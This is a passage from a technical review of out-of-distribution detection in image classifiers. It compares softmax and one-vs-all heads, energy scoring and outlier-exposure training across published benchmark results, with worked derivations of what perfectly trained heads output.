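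| Training and score | Balanced accuracy | AUROC, cars | AUROC, textures | AUROC, flowers | FPR95, cars | FPR95, textures | FPR95, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, MSP | 0.934 | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 | 1.000 | 0.942 | 1.000 |
| Softmax, energy | 0.934 | 0.516 | 0.777 | 0.404 | 0.995 | 0.956 | 0.996 |
| Independent heads | 0.942 | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 | 0.904 | 0.660 | 0.745 |
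| WOODS (outlier data) | 0.916 | 0.777 | 0.874 | 0.762 | 0.858 | 0.597 | 0.847 |
| Outlier exposure (outlier data) | 0.936 | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 | 0.551 | 0.276 | 0.847 |
| Energy fine-tuning (outlier data) | 0.923 | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 | 0.306 | 0.231 | 0.212 |
| Heads plus an "unknown" head (outlier data) | 0.944 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

Replacing the softmax output with independent heads raised the AUROC on all three sets, by 0.269 on cars, 0.069 on textures and 0.379 on flowers. Balanced accuracy rose slightly. Shah suggests considering independent heads as a stronger default baseline.

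Energy scoring raised the softmax network's AUROC by 0.034 on cars and 0.002 on textures and lowered it by 0.011 on flowers, which hardly supports Shah's claim that energy scoring alone gave a meaningful improvement. Energy keeps the overall level of the logits, as the lowest negative probability does, so reading that level from the softmax network was not enough to match the independent heads. Their better results must come mostly from their training.

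These results are still poor for a working detector. If FPR95 means the share of unknown images accepted, a threshold that keeps 95% of the leaves also accepts 90% of the cars, 66% of the textures and 75% of the flowers. Shah does not state which group counts as positive, so the figures may instead give the share of leaves wrongly flagged. Cars were about as hard to detect as flowers for most methods, though a person would find cars much easier to tell from leaves.

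The outlier data were 1,600 pictures from ImageNet-O, a set of objects outside the ImageNet classes that ImageNet classifiers mislabel with high confidence. Outlier exposure trains the softmax output to give all classes equal probability on these pictures, and energy fine-tuning pushes the energy scores of leaves and outliers apart. WOODS uses an unlabelled mixture, here about half leaves and half outliers. Independent heads trained without outliers scored higher than WOODS on flowers and came within 0.032 of outlier exposure.

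The last row is also a one-vs-all design. Shah added a sixth head for "unknown", trained it on the outliers and used its probability as the score. This score separated all three test sets from the leaves almost perfectly, although none of those sets had appeared in training. Shah treats the result as an upper bound and leaves it out of the ranking because the method needs labelled outliers from the start. That seems too strict, since outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning were trained on the same 1,600 pictures.

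Two problems weaken the comparison without outlier data. The softmax baseline did worse than guessing on cars and flowers, so almost any change could have improved it. Shah also reports two AUROCs for MSP on flowers, 0.415 and 0.58, without explaining the difference. Since 1 − 0.415 is 0.585, one of the two calculations may have used the score with its sign reversed. If the baseline is 0.58, the gain from independent heads on flowers is 0.21 instead of 0.38.

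Shah also scored the softmax network by how far an image's features lay from those of its five nearest training images. This gave an AUROC of 0.81 on flowers, slightly above the independent heads' 0.794. The softmax network's features already separated flowers from leaves fairly well, but its output layer lost most of that information. Anyone who can store the training features could therefore get a similar improvement on flowers without retraining the network.

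Shah reports the best configuration from a small search for each method and mentions no repeat runs. Gains of 0.27 or more are far larger than the run-to-run variation Genç and colleagues measured, but that measurement used different data. The experiment is a good reason to try independent heads on a narrow set of images, though it is hard to predict from it how much they will help.

### Mixed results on CIFAR

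Padhy and colleagues reported large gains in 2020, which differed clearly between ten and a hundred classes. They trained networks with softmax and one-vs-all outputs, each with ordinary and distance-based logits, and used the highest class probability as the confidence score. The table gives the AUROC. "House numbers" refers to SVHN, a far-OOD set of street-view digits, and the two CIFAR sets are near-OOD for each other.

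| Training | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 against house numbers | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 against house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.733 | 0.703 | 0.800 | 0.642 |
| Softmax, distance-based | 0.748 | 0.826 | 0.786 | 0.674 |
| One-vs-all | 0.845 | 0.893 | 0.802 | 0.670 |
| One-vs-all, distance-based | 0.681 | 0.619 | 0.767 | 0.597 |

With ten classes, ordinary one-vs-all heads beat the softmax baseline by 0.112 on the near set and 0.190 on the far set. With a hundred classes, the gains were 0.002 and 0.028. The 0.002 gain is negligible, and the 0.028 gain could be due to chance if it comes from single runs.

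Cheng and colleagues cite this work as evidence that one-vs-all training could not improve the AUROC. In the table, however, one-vs-all training with ordinary logits scored higher than softmax in all four tests. Their claim does hold for the distance-based one-vs-all network, which scored lower than softmax in all four. They may have meant that version, since they build on distance-based logits themselves.

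The ten-class result has a different weakness, its softmax baseline. Genç and colleagues trained an ordinary softmax ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and got an average AUROC of 0.882 on near-OOD sets and 0.910 on far-OOD sets, both higher than the figures for Padhy and colleagues' one-vs-all network. The comparison is rough because the test sets only partly overlap and the scores differ slightly. It still suggests that much of the gain came from the baseline softmax network being poor and might not appear with a good one.

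It is also unclear which network produced the AUROC figures. Padhy and colleagues describe their CIFAR-10 network as a ResNet-20, but the caption above the figures lists a Wide ResNet 28-10, which is far larger. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to try both.

### Why two measures disagree about distance-based heads

The distance-based one-vs-all network had the worst AUROC in every test, but Padhy and colleagues also present curves on which it does well. For these curves, they mixed familiar and unknown images, kept only those above a confidence threshold, and measured the accuracy of the labels on the images they kept, counting every unknown image as an error.

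A network does better on these curves if it gives low confidence to unknown images and to familiar images that it misclassifies. But low confidence on any familiar image lowers AUROC, even if the network misclassifies that image.

Suppose a test has 100 familiar images and 100 unknown ones, and two networks each classify 80 of the familiar images correctly. Both networks assign a confidence of 0.9 to the images they classify correctly and 0.3 to the unknown images. The first network assigns 0.2 to the 20 familiar images it misclassifies, while the second assigns 0.9 to its 20 mistakes.

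| Network | Confidence on mistakes | Accuracy above a threshold of 0.5 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 100% | 0.80 |
| Second | 0.9 | 80% | 1.00 |

The first network is safer if the system acts on every label it accepts. The second is better for finding new classes, for example to collect pictures of species the classifier does not yet cover.

On CIFAR-10, the overlap between unknown images and misclassified familiar ones cannot fully explain the distance-based network's low AUROC, as Padhy and colleagues suggest it does. If every correctly classified image scored above every unknown one, the AUROC would be at least as high as the classification accuracy. The AUROC was 0.619, so the accuracy would have to be 62% or less, far below what CIFAR-10 networks normally reach. Many of the unknown images, which were house numbers, must therefore have scored above some correctly classified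 images too.

### Better calibration without better detection

Padhy and colleagues succeeded mainly in improving calibration, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy. They measured it by the expected calibration error. To calculate this error, predictions are grouped into 15 ranges of confidence, and the gap between average confidence and accuracy is found for each range. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of images in each range. A range with an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 80% has a gap of 0.1.

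On CIFAR images with corruptions such as motion blur and snow, at five levels of severity, the one-vs-all networks classified about as accurately as the softmax ones and had lower calibration errors, especially at high severity. The distance-based version did best. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with ordinary one-vs-all heads was also better calibrated than its softmax counterpart under severe corruption.

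The benefit was smaller on text. In a test with 150 kinds of user request, averaged over five runs, the calibration error was 0.079 with softmax, 0.078 with ordinary one-vs-all heads and 0.052 with distance-based ones. The distance-based heads were about one percentage point less accurate than softmax.

A low calibration error can also be a coincidence. The distance-based softmax network was underconfident on clean CIFAR-10 images, so its calibration error fell as corruption brought its accuracy down closer to its confidence.

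Wójcik and colleagues ran a similar test on corrupted CIFAR-10 images with SLOVA, their score for "this class and no other". Its median calibration error was 0.027, compared with 0.133 for softmax. SLOVA's fitted curve contributes to this result, so it is fairer to compare SLOVA with a softmax network that also has a fitted correction. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one fitted number, reduced softmax's error to 0.049. An ensemble of several softmax networks reached 0.024 but required several times as much computation.

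None of this measures OOD detection, because a blurred truck still belongs to the truck class. For unknown images, Wójcik and colleagues report only the average confidence. SLOVA's average was lower than softmax's in all 12 pairs of training and test sets. After training on CIFAR-10, for example, SLOVA averaged 0.64 on both house numbers and CIFAR-100, while softmax averaged 0.80 and 0.76, respectively.

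Low average confidence on unknown images is desirable only if confidence on familiar images stays high. Squaring every confidence value would lower the average without changing how the images rank, so the AUROC would stay the same. SLOVA would be expected to give lower values because it multiplies probabilities and uses a curve fitted partly on noise. Those lower values don't show that SLOVA separates unknown images from familiar ones better than softmax does.

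Two details of the set-up may also have favoured SLOVA. Wójcik and colleagues adjusted its learning rate and weight decay to protect its accuracy but kept the original settings for softmax. They also left the ImageNet test pictures at 224 × 224 pixels, while all other images were 32 × 32. SLOVA's advantage was largest on these ImageNet pictures, at 0.18 against 0.86 for softmax after training on CIFAR-10, and their larger size could account for some of it.

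### Giving the softmax network a better score

Cheng and colleagues used much stronger scores for the softmax baselines. The table shows some of their AUROC results. The CIFAR columns show averages over six unknown sets, using a ResNet-18. The other two columns use 500 ImageNet classes. The last two rows use their combined score for unknown images and likely mistakes, and the hybrid row adds the softmax-like loss.

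| Training and score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, MSP | 0.916 | 0.766 | 0.834 | 0.864 |
| Softmax, highest logit | 0.926 | 0.810 | 0.878 | 0.871 |
| Softmax, energy | 0.922 | 0.814 | 0.880 | 0.856 |
| Distance-based softmax, highest probability | 0.919 | 0.786 | 0.838 | 0.876 |
| Distance-based one-vs-all | 0.943 | 0.809 | 0.868 | 0.912 |
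| Distance-based hybrid | 0.947 | 0.815 | 0.859 | 0.907 |

One-vs-all training beats MSP in every column, by 0.027 to 0.048. It beats the energy score by 0.021 on CIFAR-10 and 0.056 with DeiT-S, but trails it by 0.005 on CIFAR-100 and 0.012 with the ResNet-50. Someone with a trained softmax ResNet-50 would have done better in this test by switching to the energy score than by retraining the model one-vs-all.

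The one-vs-all and distance-based softmax networks use the same type of logit, and one-vs-all training gives an AUROC 0.023 to 0.036 higher. But the two networks are also scored differently. On the CIFAR sets, Cheng and colleagues also scored the distance-based softmax network directly by its distances, which keep information that the softmax function removes. Its AUROC rose to 0.936 on CIFAR-10 and 0.790 on CIFAR-100, which reduced the lead of one-vs-all training to 0.007 and 0.019. Most of the apparent benefit of the one-vs-all loss on CIFAR-10 therefore came from the difference in scoring.

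The most encouraging result came from DeiT-S, where one-vs-all training reached 0.912, compared with 0.899 for the best softmax score, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. However, the network's features came from earlier training on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the result applies to adding heads to a strong existing network, which is common in practice.

The unknown images in the CIFAR tests come from six sets showing digits, textures or scenery, and those in the ImageNet tests show textures, so these results cover only far-OOD images. Cheng and colleagues averaged over repeated samples of unknown images, which reduces noise from the test sets but not variation between training runs.

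On CIFAR-100 with the ResNet-18, a single hybrid score did nearly as well as the better of the two softmax scores at both detecting unknown images and detecting misclassified ones. It matched the energy score on unknown images, and its average error over growing shares of familiar images was 6.7%, against 8.3% for energy and 6.4% for MSP.

### Separate networks against an ensemble

OVNNI needs a network for every class, and averaging several networks tends to improve detection whatever their loss, so comparing it with a single softmax network would be unfair. Franchi and colleagues therefore included an ensemble with the same number of softmax networks, which start from different random weights, and averaged their probabilities. The table gives the AUROC. In the last three rows, the networks label every pixel of a street scene, and the unknown items are objects in the scene.

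| Familiar and unknown data | Softmax, MSP | Softmax ensemble | One-vs-all networks | OVNNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits and letters | 0.940 | 0.972 | 0.989 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers | 0.804 | 0.930 | 0.885 | 0.922 |
| CamVid street scenes | 0.754 | 0.797 | 0.971 | 0.961 |
| StreetHazards street scenes | 0.887 | 0.900 | 0.916 | 0.912 |
| BDD Anomaly street scenes | 0.860 | 0.870 | 0.870 | 0.872 |

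On CIFAR-10, OVNNI did much better than MSP, but the softmax ensemble did slightly better than OVNNI. The ensemble's FPR95 was 19.3%, compared with 23.3% for OVNNI and 30.9% for the one-vs-all networks alone. Multiplying by the softmax probability helped on CIFAR-10, though it slightly reduced the AUROC on two of the three sets of street scenes.

Franchi and colleagues argue that OVNNI is still preferable on CIFAR-10 because its calibration error is lower, at 0.187 against 0.422 for the ensemble. That would matter to someone who reads the outputs as probabilities, but setting a threshold on held-out images requires a good ranking, and the ensemble ranks images better.

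The gain was much larger on CamVid than on the other two sets. Franchi and colleagues made pedestrians, bicycles and cars unknown by marking their pixels as unlabelled in the training scenes. If the one-vs-all networks counted those pixels as negatives instead of skipping them, they learned directly to reject the unknown objects, which might explain the larger gain. Outside CamVid, the one-vs-all designs led the ensemble by at most 0.021, and the lead was more than trivial only on digits and StreetHazards.

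### An unseen skin disease

Most of these tests use unknown images that no one would confuse with the familiar classes. The BinaryHeads experiment by Mohseni and colleagues is closer to real use. They held back one skin disease, actinic keratosis, from training, and it made up 19% of the 2,331 test images. All the images were of the same type, so the detector could not rely on a change of camera or subject.

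BinaryHeads labelled 65.2% of the test images correctly, if rejecting an actinic keratosis image counts as correct. Its balanced accuracy over the eight categories was 58.1%. Mohseni and colleagues also tested MSP and energy detectors and varied the number of unknown images. They report higher balanced accuracy for BinaryHeads than for those detectors and similar overall accuracy, but they show this only in a graph and give no AUROC.

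Some of BinaryHeads' lead over the softmax baseline came from classifying the known diseases better, since it performed well against the baseline even with rejection switched off. It also had a separate threshold for each disease, whereas the softmax detectors had one threshold for all diseases. The separate thresholds raised balanced accuracy by 0.68 percentage points even when the test contained no unknown images.

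The main thresholds were chosen on a validation set that included 428 images of actinic keratosis, the disease meant to be unknown. To test how much this mattered, Mohseni and colleagues also chose thresholds using only the seven known diseases. Accuracy fell by 0.26 points and balanced accuracy by 0.37, so a clinic could set thresholds without examples of a new disease and lose little accuracy. When few unknown images were present, rejection lowered overall accuracy because the loss from rejecting known cases outweighed the gain from catching unknown ones.

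### Other losses and longer class lists

The most carefully controlled of these experiments, by Genç and colleagues, favours ordinary softmax. They compared the softmax loss with three others on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and 200 ImageNet classes. Prototype loss applies a softmax to distances from class centres. Triplet loss pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. Average-precision loss trains the network to rank images of a class above all other images. The table gives the average AUROC over five runs.

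| Loss | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.882 | 0.910 | 0.809 | 0.805 | 0.835 | 0.912 |
| Prototype | 0.879 | 0.913 | 0.800 | 0.799 | 0.808 | 0.897 |
| Triplet | 0.889 | 0.923 | 0.770 | 0.805 | 0.744 | 0.847 |
| Average-precision | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.793 | 0.777 | 0.825 | 0.905 |

Softmax scored slightly below the best alternative on CIFAR-10 and was ahead or about level elsewhere. The prototype method did worse than ordinary softmax on all three near-OOD tests, which is a reason for caution about distance-based logits. The triplet network scored far below softmax on ImageNet and was also much less accurate there, at 68% against 87%.

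Average-precision loss resembles one-vs-all training in that it takes each class in turn and treats all other images as negatives, but it depends only on the order of the scores within a class. Adding a constant to every image's score for "cat" leaves that order unchanged, so the loss, unlike a sigmoid loss, does not tie a logit of zero to even odds. Genç and colleagues then scored the network by the entropy of its softmax probabilities, which stays the same when a constant is added to all of an image's logits. The network's weak results on CIFAR-100 are therefore little evidence about negative probabilities.

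The comparison might have come out differently with sigmoid heads or with better scores for softmax. Genç and colleagues paired each loss with its customary score and did not try energy or the highest logit. Their results do show how good a well-trained softmax baseline can be. An experimenter whose CIFAR-10 baseline falls far below 0.88 on near-OOD images should find out why before crediting a new loss with the improvement.

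There is less evidence for long class lists. Several of the gains seen with ten classes shrank with a hundred, and Cheng and colleagues tested no more than 500. Padhy and colleagues trained one-vs-all heads on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, but they measured only accuracy and calibration. A full comparison would compute MSP, the highest logit and energy for both such a network and its softmax counterpart. With several training runs of each network and test sets with known classes removed, it would show whether separate heads still help at that scale.

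## Why every head can misjudge an unknown image, and what outlier data adds

One-vs-all heads have a weakness that no scoring formula removes. Each head's negative examples come only from the other known classes, although the range of things outside its class is unlimited. The cat head, for example, learns "not a cat" from pictures of dogs and cars but not teapots. *Toward an Efficient Multi-class Classification in an Open Universe* (2015) calls this a "negative set bias".

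### What perfectly trained heads would output

Take all the training images that look exactly like some image x, and let q_k be the share of them that belong to class k. Head k's average loss on these images is

−q_k log p_k − (1 − q_k) log(1 − p_k)

Its derivative with respect to p_k is (p_k − q_k) / (p_k(1 − p_k)), which is zero only at p_k = q_k. With unlimited data and a network flexible enough to produce any output, every head therefore outputs the true share.

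Each image has exactly one label, so the shares q_k add up to one, as do the outputs of perfect heads. The average softmax loss, −Σ q_k log s_k for softmax probabilities s_k, is lowest when s_k = q_k for every class. Perfect heads and a perfect softmax therefore give identical probabilities on images that could have come from the training set.

Images that never occur in training don't affect the loss. Two networks that give the same outputs for every training image of a cat, dog or car have the same loss, even if one gives a teapot a negative probability of 0.99 for every class and the other gives it a negative probability of only 0.01 for cat. One-vs-all training therefore allows all the heads to reject a teapot, but doesn't train them to do so.

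Any advantage on unknown images must therefore come from how the network extrapolates, which depends on its architecture, features and training. This advantage can be repeatable, but the loss doesn't guarantee it for a new kind of image.

### Unknown images with familiar features

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a classifier trained only on known classes is unsuited to detecting out-of-distribution images. In their main example, a network trained to separate cats from dogs is given an image of an airplane. If the airplane happens to have the feature the network uses to tell cats from dogs, the network may classify it as a cat with high confidence, even though it looks nothing like one.

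The same can happen with separate heads. Suppose pointed ears are enough to separate the two animals, and the airplane's tail fin triggers the same feature. The logits might be 4 for cat and −4 for dog, which gives negative probabilities of 0.018 and 0.982. The lowest negative probability is small and the margin is large, so the airplane passes both tests.

Li, Lu and colleagues demonstrated this kind of error with a small network trained to tell cars from trucks. It classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks. They also trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks. It reached 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with its features for cats, and a score based on distances between features had an AUROC of only 0.537 for detecting the dogs.

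These were softmax networks, and one-vs-all training might produce somewhat different features. But when the training set has no dogs, training a one-vs-all cat head doesn't favor features that separate cats from dogs any more than softmax training does. If two images have the same features, every head gives them the same output, so no score computed from the heads can distinguish them.

The critique also concerns ambiguous familiar images. ImageNet photographs that show several labelled objects tend to get uncertain predictions, and scores based on uncertainty separated them from unknown images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Separate heads can avoid this problem by accepting the same photograph, but this requires labelling every object in the training photographs. If each training photograph has only one label, accurate heads must divide the probability among the possible labels. For a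 photograph that is equally likely to carry any of five labels, each of the five heads outputs 0.2, so the lowest negative probability is 0.8.

Some apparent failures come from faulty test sets. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports a benchmark whose supposedly unknown images included a class used in training. Correcting the protocol raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

### Far from the training data

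A second kind of failure occurs for inputs with extreme values. Most image networks use ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive numbers unchanged. This makes each logit a piecewise linear function of the image. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, examine what happens when you multiply an image x by an ever larger number α. Eventually the input stays within one linear piece, where

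z_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k

Here v_k and a_k no longer change, so each logit rises or falls in a straight line. Hein and colleagues prove that the highest softmax probability approaches 1 for almost any starting image if no two classes have the same v_k.

For separate heads, the result depends on the signs of the slopes v_k · x. Suppose the slopes for cat, dog and car are −0.5, −1 and −2, and ignore the constants a_k. At α = 10 the logits are −5, −10 and −20. Softmax gives cat a probability of 0.993, but the separate heads correctly reject the input because their lowest negative probability is 0.993. If the cat slope were +0.5 instead, the cat logit would be 5, and the cat head would accept the input with a probability of 0.993.

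One rising logit is therefore enough to cause a false acceptance. A base-rate bias of −6.9 would only delay it, because a slope of 0.5 offsets that bias by α = 14. Training on known images does not force all the slopes to be negative far from those images.

As with the theorem behind SLOVA, bounded pixel values limit the relevance to photographs, so shared features are probably the bigger danger in practice.

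### Distances, limits on features and pretraining

Distance-based logits largely solve the far-away problem. As α grows, the features usually move away from every class centre, so all the heads eventually reject the input. This fails if the network's features stop changing along that path. Distances also do not help with a dog image whose features lie next to the cat centre.

Hein and colleagues prove a similar result for radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of terms that shrink with distance from the training images. Far from those images, all the logits approach zero and softmax gives every class nearly the same probability. With sigmoids, however, a logit of zero means a probability of 0.5, so the heads would also need negative biases to reject the input.

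Another option is to limit the length of the feature vector. If ‖f(x)‖ is at most R, then

z_k ≤ R‖w_k‖ + b_k

With R = 10, ‖w_k‖ = 0.5 and b_k = −1, the logit is at most 4 and the head's probability is at most 0.982. This bound stops the logit from growing without limit, but it must still allow high outputs for real cats, and an unknown image with the same features as a cat will get the same output. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class and proves that this class dominates the original ones far from the data.

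Pretraining on many kinds of images is a better remedy for missing features, since a network that has learned to recognise dogs is less likely to confuse them with cats. Li, Lu and colleagues found that it generally improves detection but does not solve the problem. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both known and unknown images to measure how well any detector could do with those features. Even with a very large pretrained network, this classifier's AUROC was below 0.95 on ImageNet-OOD, a set of objects outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The best ordinary detector did considerably worse, so it also failed to use some of the information in the features.

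Across 14 ImageNet networks and three sets of unknown images, MSP, the highest logit and the energy score each had an average FPR95 above 60%, which means they caught on average fewer than 40% of the unknown images while flagging 5% of the familiar ones. These scores may still help choose which images a person should check, but they don't justify assuming that the accepted images are familiar.

### Labelling outliers "no" for every head

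Outlier data gives the heads the negative examples they lack. The builder collects images of other things and sets y_k = 0 for every class. The loss becomes

L = average of L_OVA over known images + λ × average of −Σ_k log(1 − p_k) over outliers

where λ sets the weight of the outliers. The second sum is minus the logarithm of the product of all the negative probabilities, so it is small only when every head rejects the outlier.

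An outlier is a negative example for every head, so the gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is p_k, the probability that head k assigns to its class. Training therefore pushes down hardest on the logits of the heads that assign the outlier the highest probabilities.

Outliers also change what perfect heads output. Let d_in(x) and d_out(x) be the densities of known images and outliers at x, and define

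r = d_in(x) / (d_in(x) + λ d_out(x))

This is the probability that an image like x comes from the known classes, when outliers are λ times as common as known images. Repeating the earlier derivation with the additional negatives gives

p_k = r × q_k

The outputs now add up to r instead of one, so 1 − Σ p_k is the probability that the image is an outlier. This probability ranks images by the density ratio that Paplhám and colleagues identify as the best possible score. But the ranking is optimal only for unknown images distributed like the training outliers, and the heads are again extrapolating on any other unknown images.

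Each outlier is a negative for all K heads, which worsens the class imbalance. If there are as many outliers as known images and λ = 1, the share of positives per head falls from 1/K to 1/(2K). For 1,000 classes, the starting bias that matches this share changes from −6.9 to −7.6.

### An "unknown" class and outlier exposure

A softmax classifier can learn from the same outliers if it has an extra class for them. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) calls this a "garbage" class and gives it a lower weight when outliers outnumber the images of each known class. A perfect classifier of this kind outputs r × q_k for each known class, as the heads do, and 1 − r for the extra class. Shah's "unknown" head, which is also trained on outliers, is the sigmoid version of this extra class.

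Outlier exposure keeps the original K classes and trains the softmax to give each of them a probability of 1/K on outliers. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that a perfect network then outputs

r × q_k + (1 − r)/K

They also show that energy fine-tuning ranks images by r if the network is perfect.

These formulas can rank images differently. Suppose an ambiguous picture of a known animal has class shares of 40%, 35% and 25% and an r of 0.9. A lynx looks like a cat and neither of the other two classes, but its r is only 0.36.

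| Score (high = known) | Ambiguous known animal | Lynx |
|---|---|---|
| r, from the sum of the heads or the "unknown" class | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Highest head or known-class probability | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Highest probability after outlier exposure | 0.39 | 0.57 |

Ranking by r gives the right order. Ranking by the highest head probability, which is one minus the lowest negative probability, gives a tie. The outlier exposure score ranks the lynx as more familiar than the known animal because it depends more on how clearly one class leads the others.

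In *Outlier detection by ensembling uncertainty with negative objectness*, Delić, Grcić and Šegvić (2024) subtract the highest known-class probability from the probability of the additional class, so high scores indicate an unknown image. The score would be −0.26 for the known animal and 0.28 for the lynx. They find that the additional-class probability responds to images that resemble the training outliers, while the highest known-class probability helps catch some that do not.

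### Similar results from the same training

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested how much these differences matter. They used the same WideResNet architecture for each method and took outliers from OpenImages, a large and varied photograph collection. They trained most of the networks on the same schedule, but for energy fine-tuning they started from the ordinary softmax network. The averages cover seven sets of unknown images for CIFAR-10 and six for CIFAR-100, and all figures are percentages.

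| Training and score | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Average FPR95 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 unknown | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Average FPR95 | FPR95, CIFAR-10 unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax without outliers, MSP | 95.2 | 53.0 | 60.4 | 77.2 | 67.6 | 80.6 |
| Outlier exposure, MSP | 95.1 | 15.2 | 54.1 | 77.2 | 35.0 | 84.6 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 94.1 | 18.6 | 65.6 | 73.5 | 35.9 | 92.8 |
| "Unknown" class, its probability | 95.2 | 18.8 | 72.0 | 77.6 | 31.1 | 93.9 |
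| "Unknown" class, highest known-class probability | 95.2 | 16.5 | 55.2 | 77.6 | 33.3 | 84.5 |

Outlier data greatly reduced the average error, while the choice of method made much less difference. No method was best in all five combinations of known classes and outliers. The paper recommends the highest known-class probability as the safest score when nothing is known about the unknown images. One-vs-all heads trained with outliers labelled "no" estimate the same quantity, so they should perform similarly, but this experiment did not include them.

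The outlier-trained networks have a serious weakness that the averages don't show. They made almost no errors on the far-OOD sets of noise and classroom pictures, but outliers helped little or did harm on the near-OOD sets, where each CIFAR set served as the unknown for the other. When the known classes were those of CIFAR-100, every outlier-trained network accepted more CIFAR-10 images than ordinary softmax did. Scores that estimate r did worst on both near-OOD sets, probably because they had learned to recognise OpenImages pictures rather than unfamiliar objects in general.

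### Generated outliers

Networks can also train on artificial outliers. Hein and colleagues found that training on noise images, including photographs with randomly shuffled pixels, also lowered confidence on photographs from unrelated datasets. But Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that separating photographs from noise cannot teach a network much about other photographs.

Oberdiek, Fink and Rottmann (2022), in *UQGAN*, generate images that lie just outside each known class and use them to train one-vs-all heads.

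1. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, learns to represent each known image as a short code.
2. A generator turns random numbers and a class label, such as "cat", into a new code.
3. A second network, the critic, compares the new codes with those of real cats, which keeps the generated ones close to the real ones.
4. The generator also learns to produce images that the cat head rejects, which keeps them outside the class.
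5. The autoencoder turns the code into an image x̃, which becomes a negative example for the cat head only.

For equally common classes, the loss for a real image x of class y and a generated image x̃ is

L = −log p_y(x) − (ρ/(K − 1)) Σ_{j≠y} log n_j(x) − (1 − ρ) log n_y(x̃)

The setting ρ divides the weight between real and generated negatives, and values of 0.5 to 0.6 worked best. The other heads do not train on x̃, because an image just outside the cat class might show a dog.

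Oberdiek and colleagues trained on half the classes of each dataset and tested on the other half and on other datasets. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The table gives the AUROC.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 5 classes | CIFAR-100, 50 classes | Tiny ImageNet, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, MSP | 0.725 | 0.677 | 0.615 |
| Heads without outliers | 0.725 | 0.630 | 0.552 |
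| Heads with generated outliers | 0.865 | 0.801 | 0.793 |
| Heads with real outliers | 0.914 | 0.929 | 0.958 |
| Softmax with real outliers | 0.954 | 0.862 | 0.854 |

Without outliers, the heads detected unknown images no better than softmax when there were five classes, and worse when there were more. This fits the argument that the one-vs-all loss does not guarantee an advantage. Generated outliers raised the heads' AUROC by 0.14 to 0.24. They also improved classification accuracy from 82.8% to 87.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 50.9% to 56.6% on CIFAR-100, but lowered it slightly on Tiny ImageNet.

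The real outliers came from the same collections as the test images, so the results in those two rows are upper limits. With more classes, the heads made better use of the real outliers than softmax did. However, the softmax baselines were weak, and generated outliers might add less to a better network.

Outliers are especially important in training for the score that Oberdiek and colleagues used, which averages the heads' probabilities, weighted by the class probabilities. For perfect heads trained without outliers on equally common classes, this average is Σ q_k², which is only 0.345 for the known animal with shares of 40%, 35% and 25%.

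### Choosing outliers and testing fairly

Outliers help most when they resemble the unknown images the system will be given. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an additional "unknown" class. The network classified bottles and cans as unknown but failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. The researchers consider a representative set of outliers unrealistic for many uses, such as driving, where unexpected events differ each time.

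A detector trained with flowers as outliers may still fail on other unknown objects, so testing it on outliers that resemble flowers can overstate its performance. For this reason, *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) takes training and test outliers from separate groups of datasets. Builders of image detectors can do the same by holding back whole categories of outliers for testing, since a random split would put flowers in both the training and test sets.

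The outliers must not include known classes either, or the cat head will learn to reject cats. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa, 2025) used about 2.4 million web images as outliers for classifiers of birds, aircraft and butterflies, after removing all images in those three categories. Removing whole categories also removes the unknown species that look most like the known ones, which would have been the most useful negatives.

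Blending known images with outliers is one way to create harder negatives. Shinohara and colleagues build on a method that mixes the pixels and the labels in the same proportions. For one-vs-all heads, an image that is 70% cat and 30% outlier would have a label of 0.7 for cat and 0 for every other class.

### Outlier training in 2025 and 2026

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (2025) still ranks training with outliers among the most effective approaches, but notes that it usually lowers accuracy on known classes or needs a special training scheme. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) finds that detectors trained on labelled examples tend to do better if the data cover the relevant cases well. *AP-OOD* (2026), which mainly concerns text, notes that such coverage is hard to achieve.

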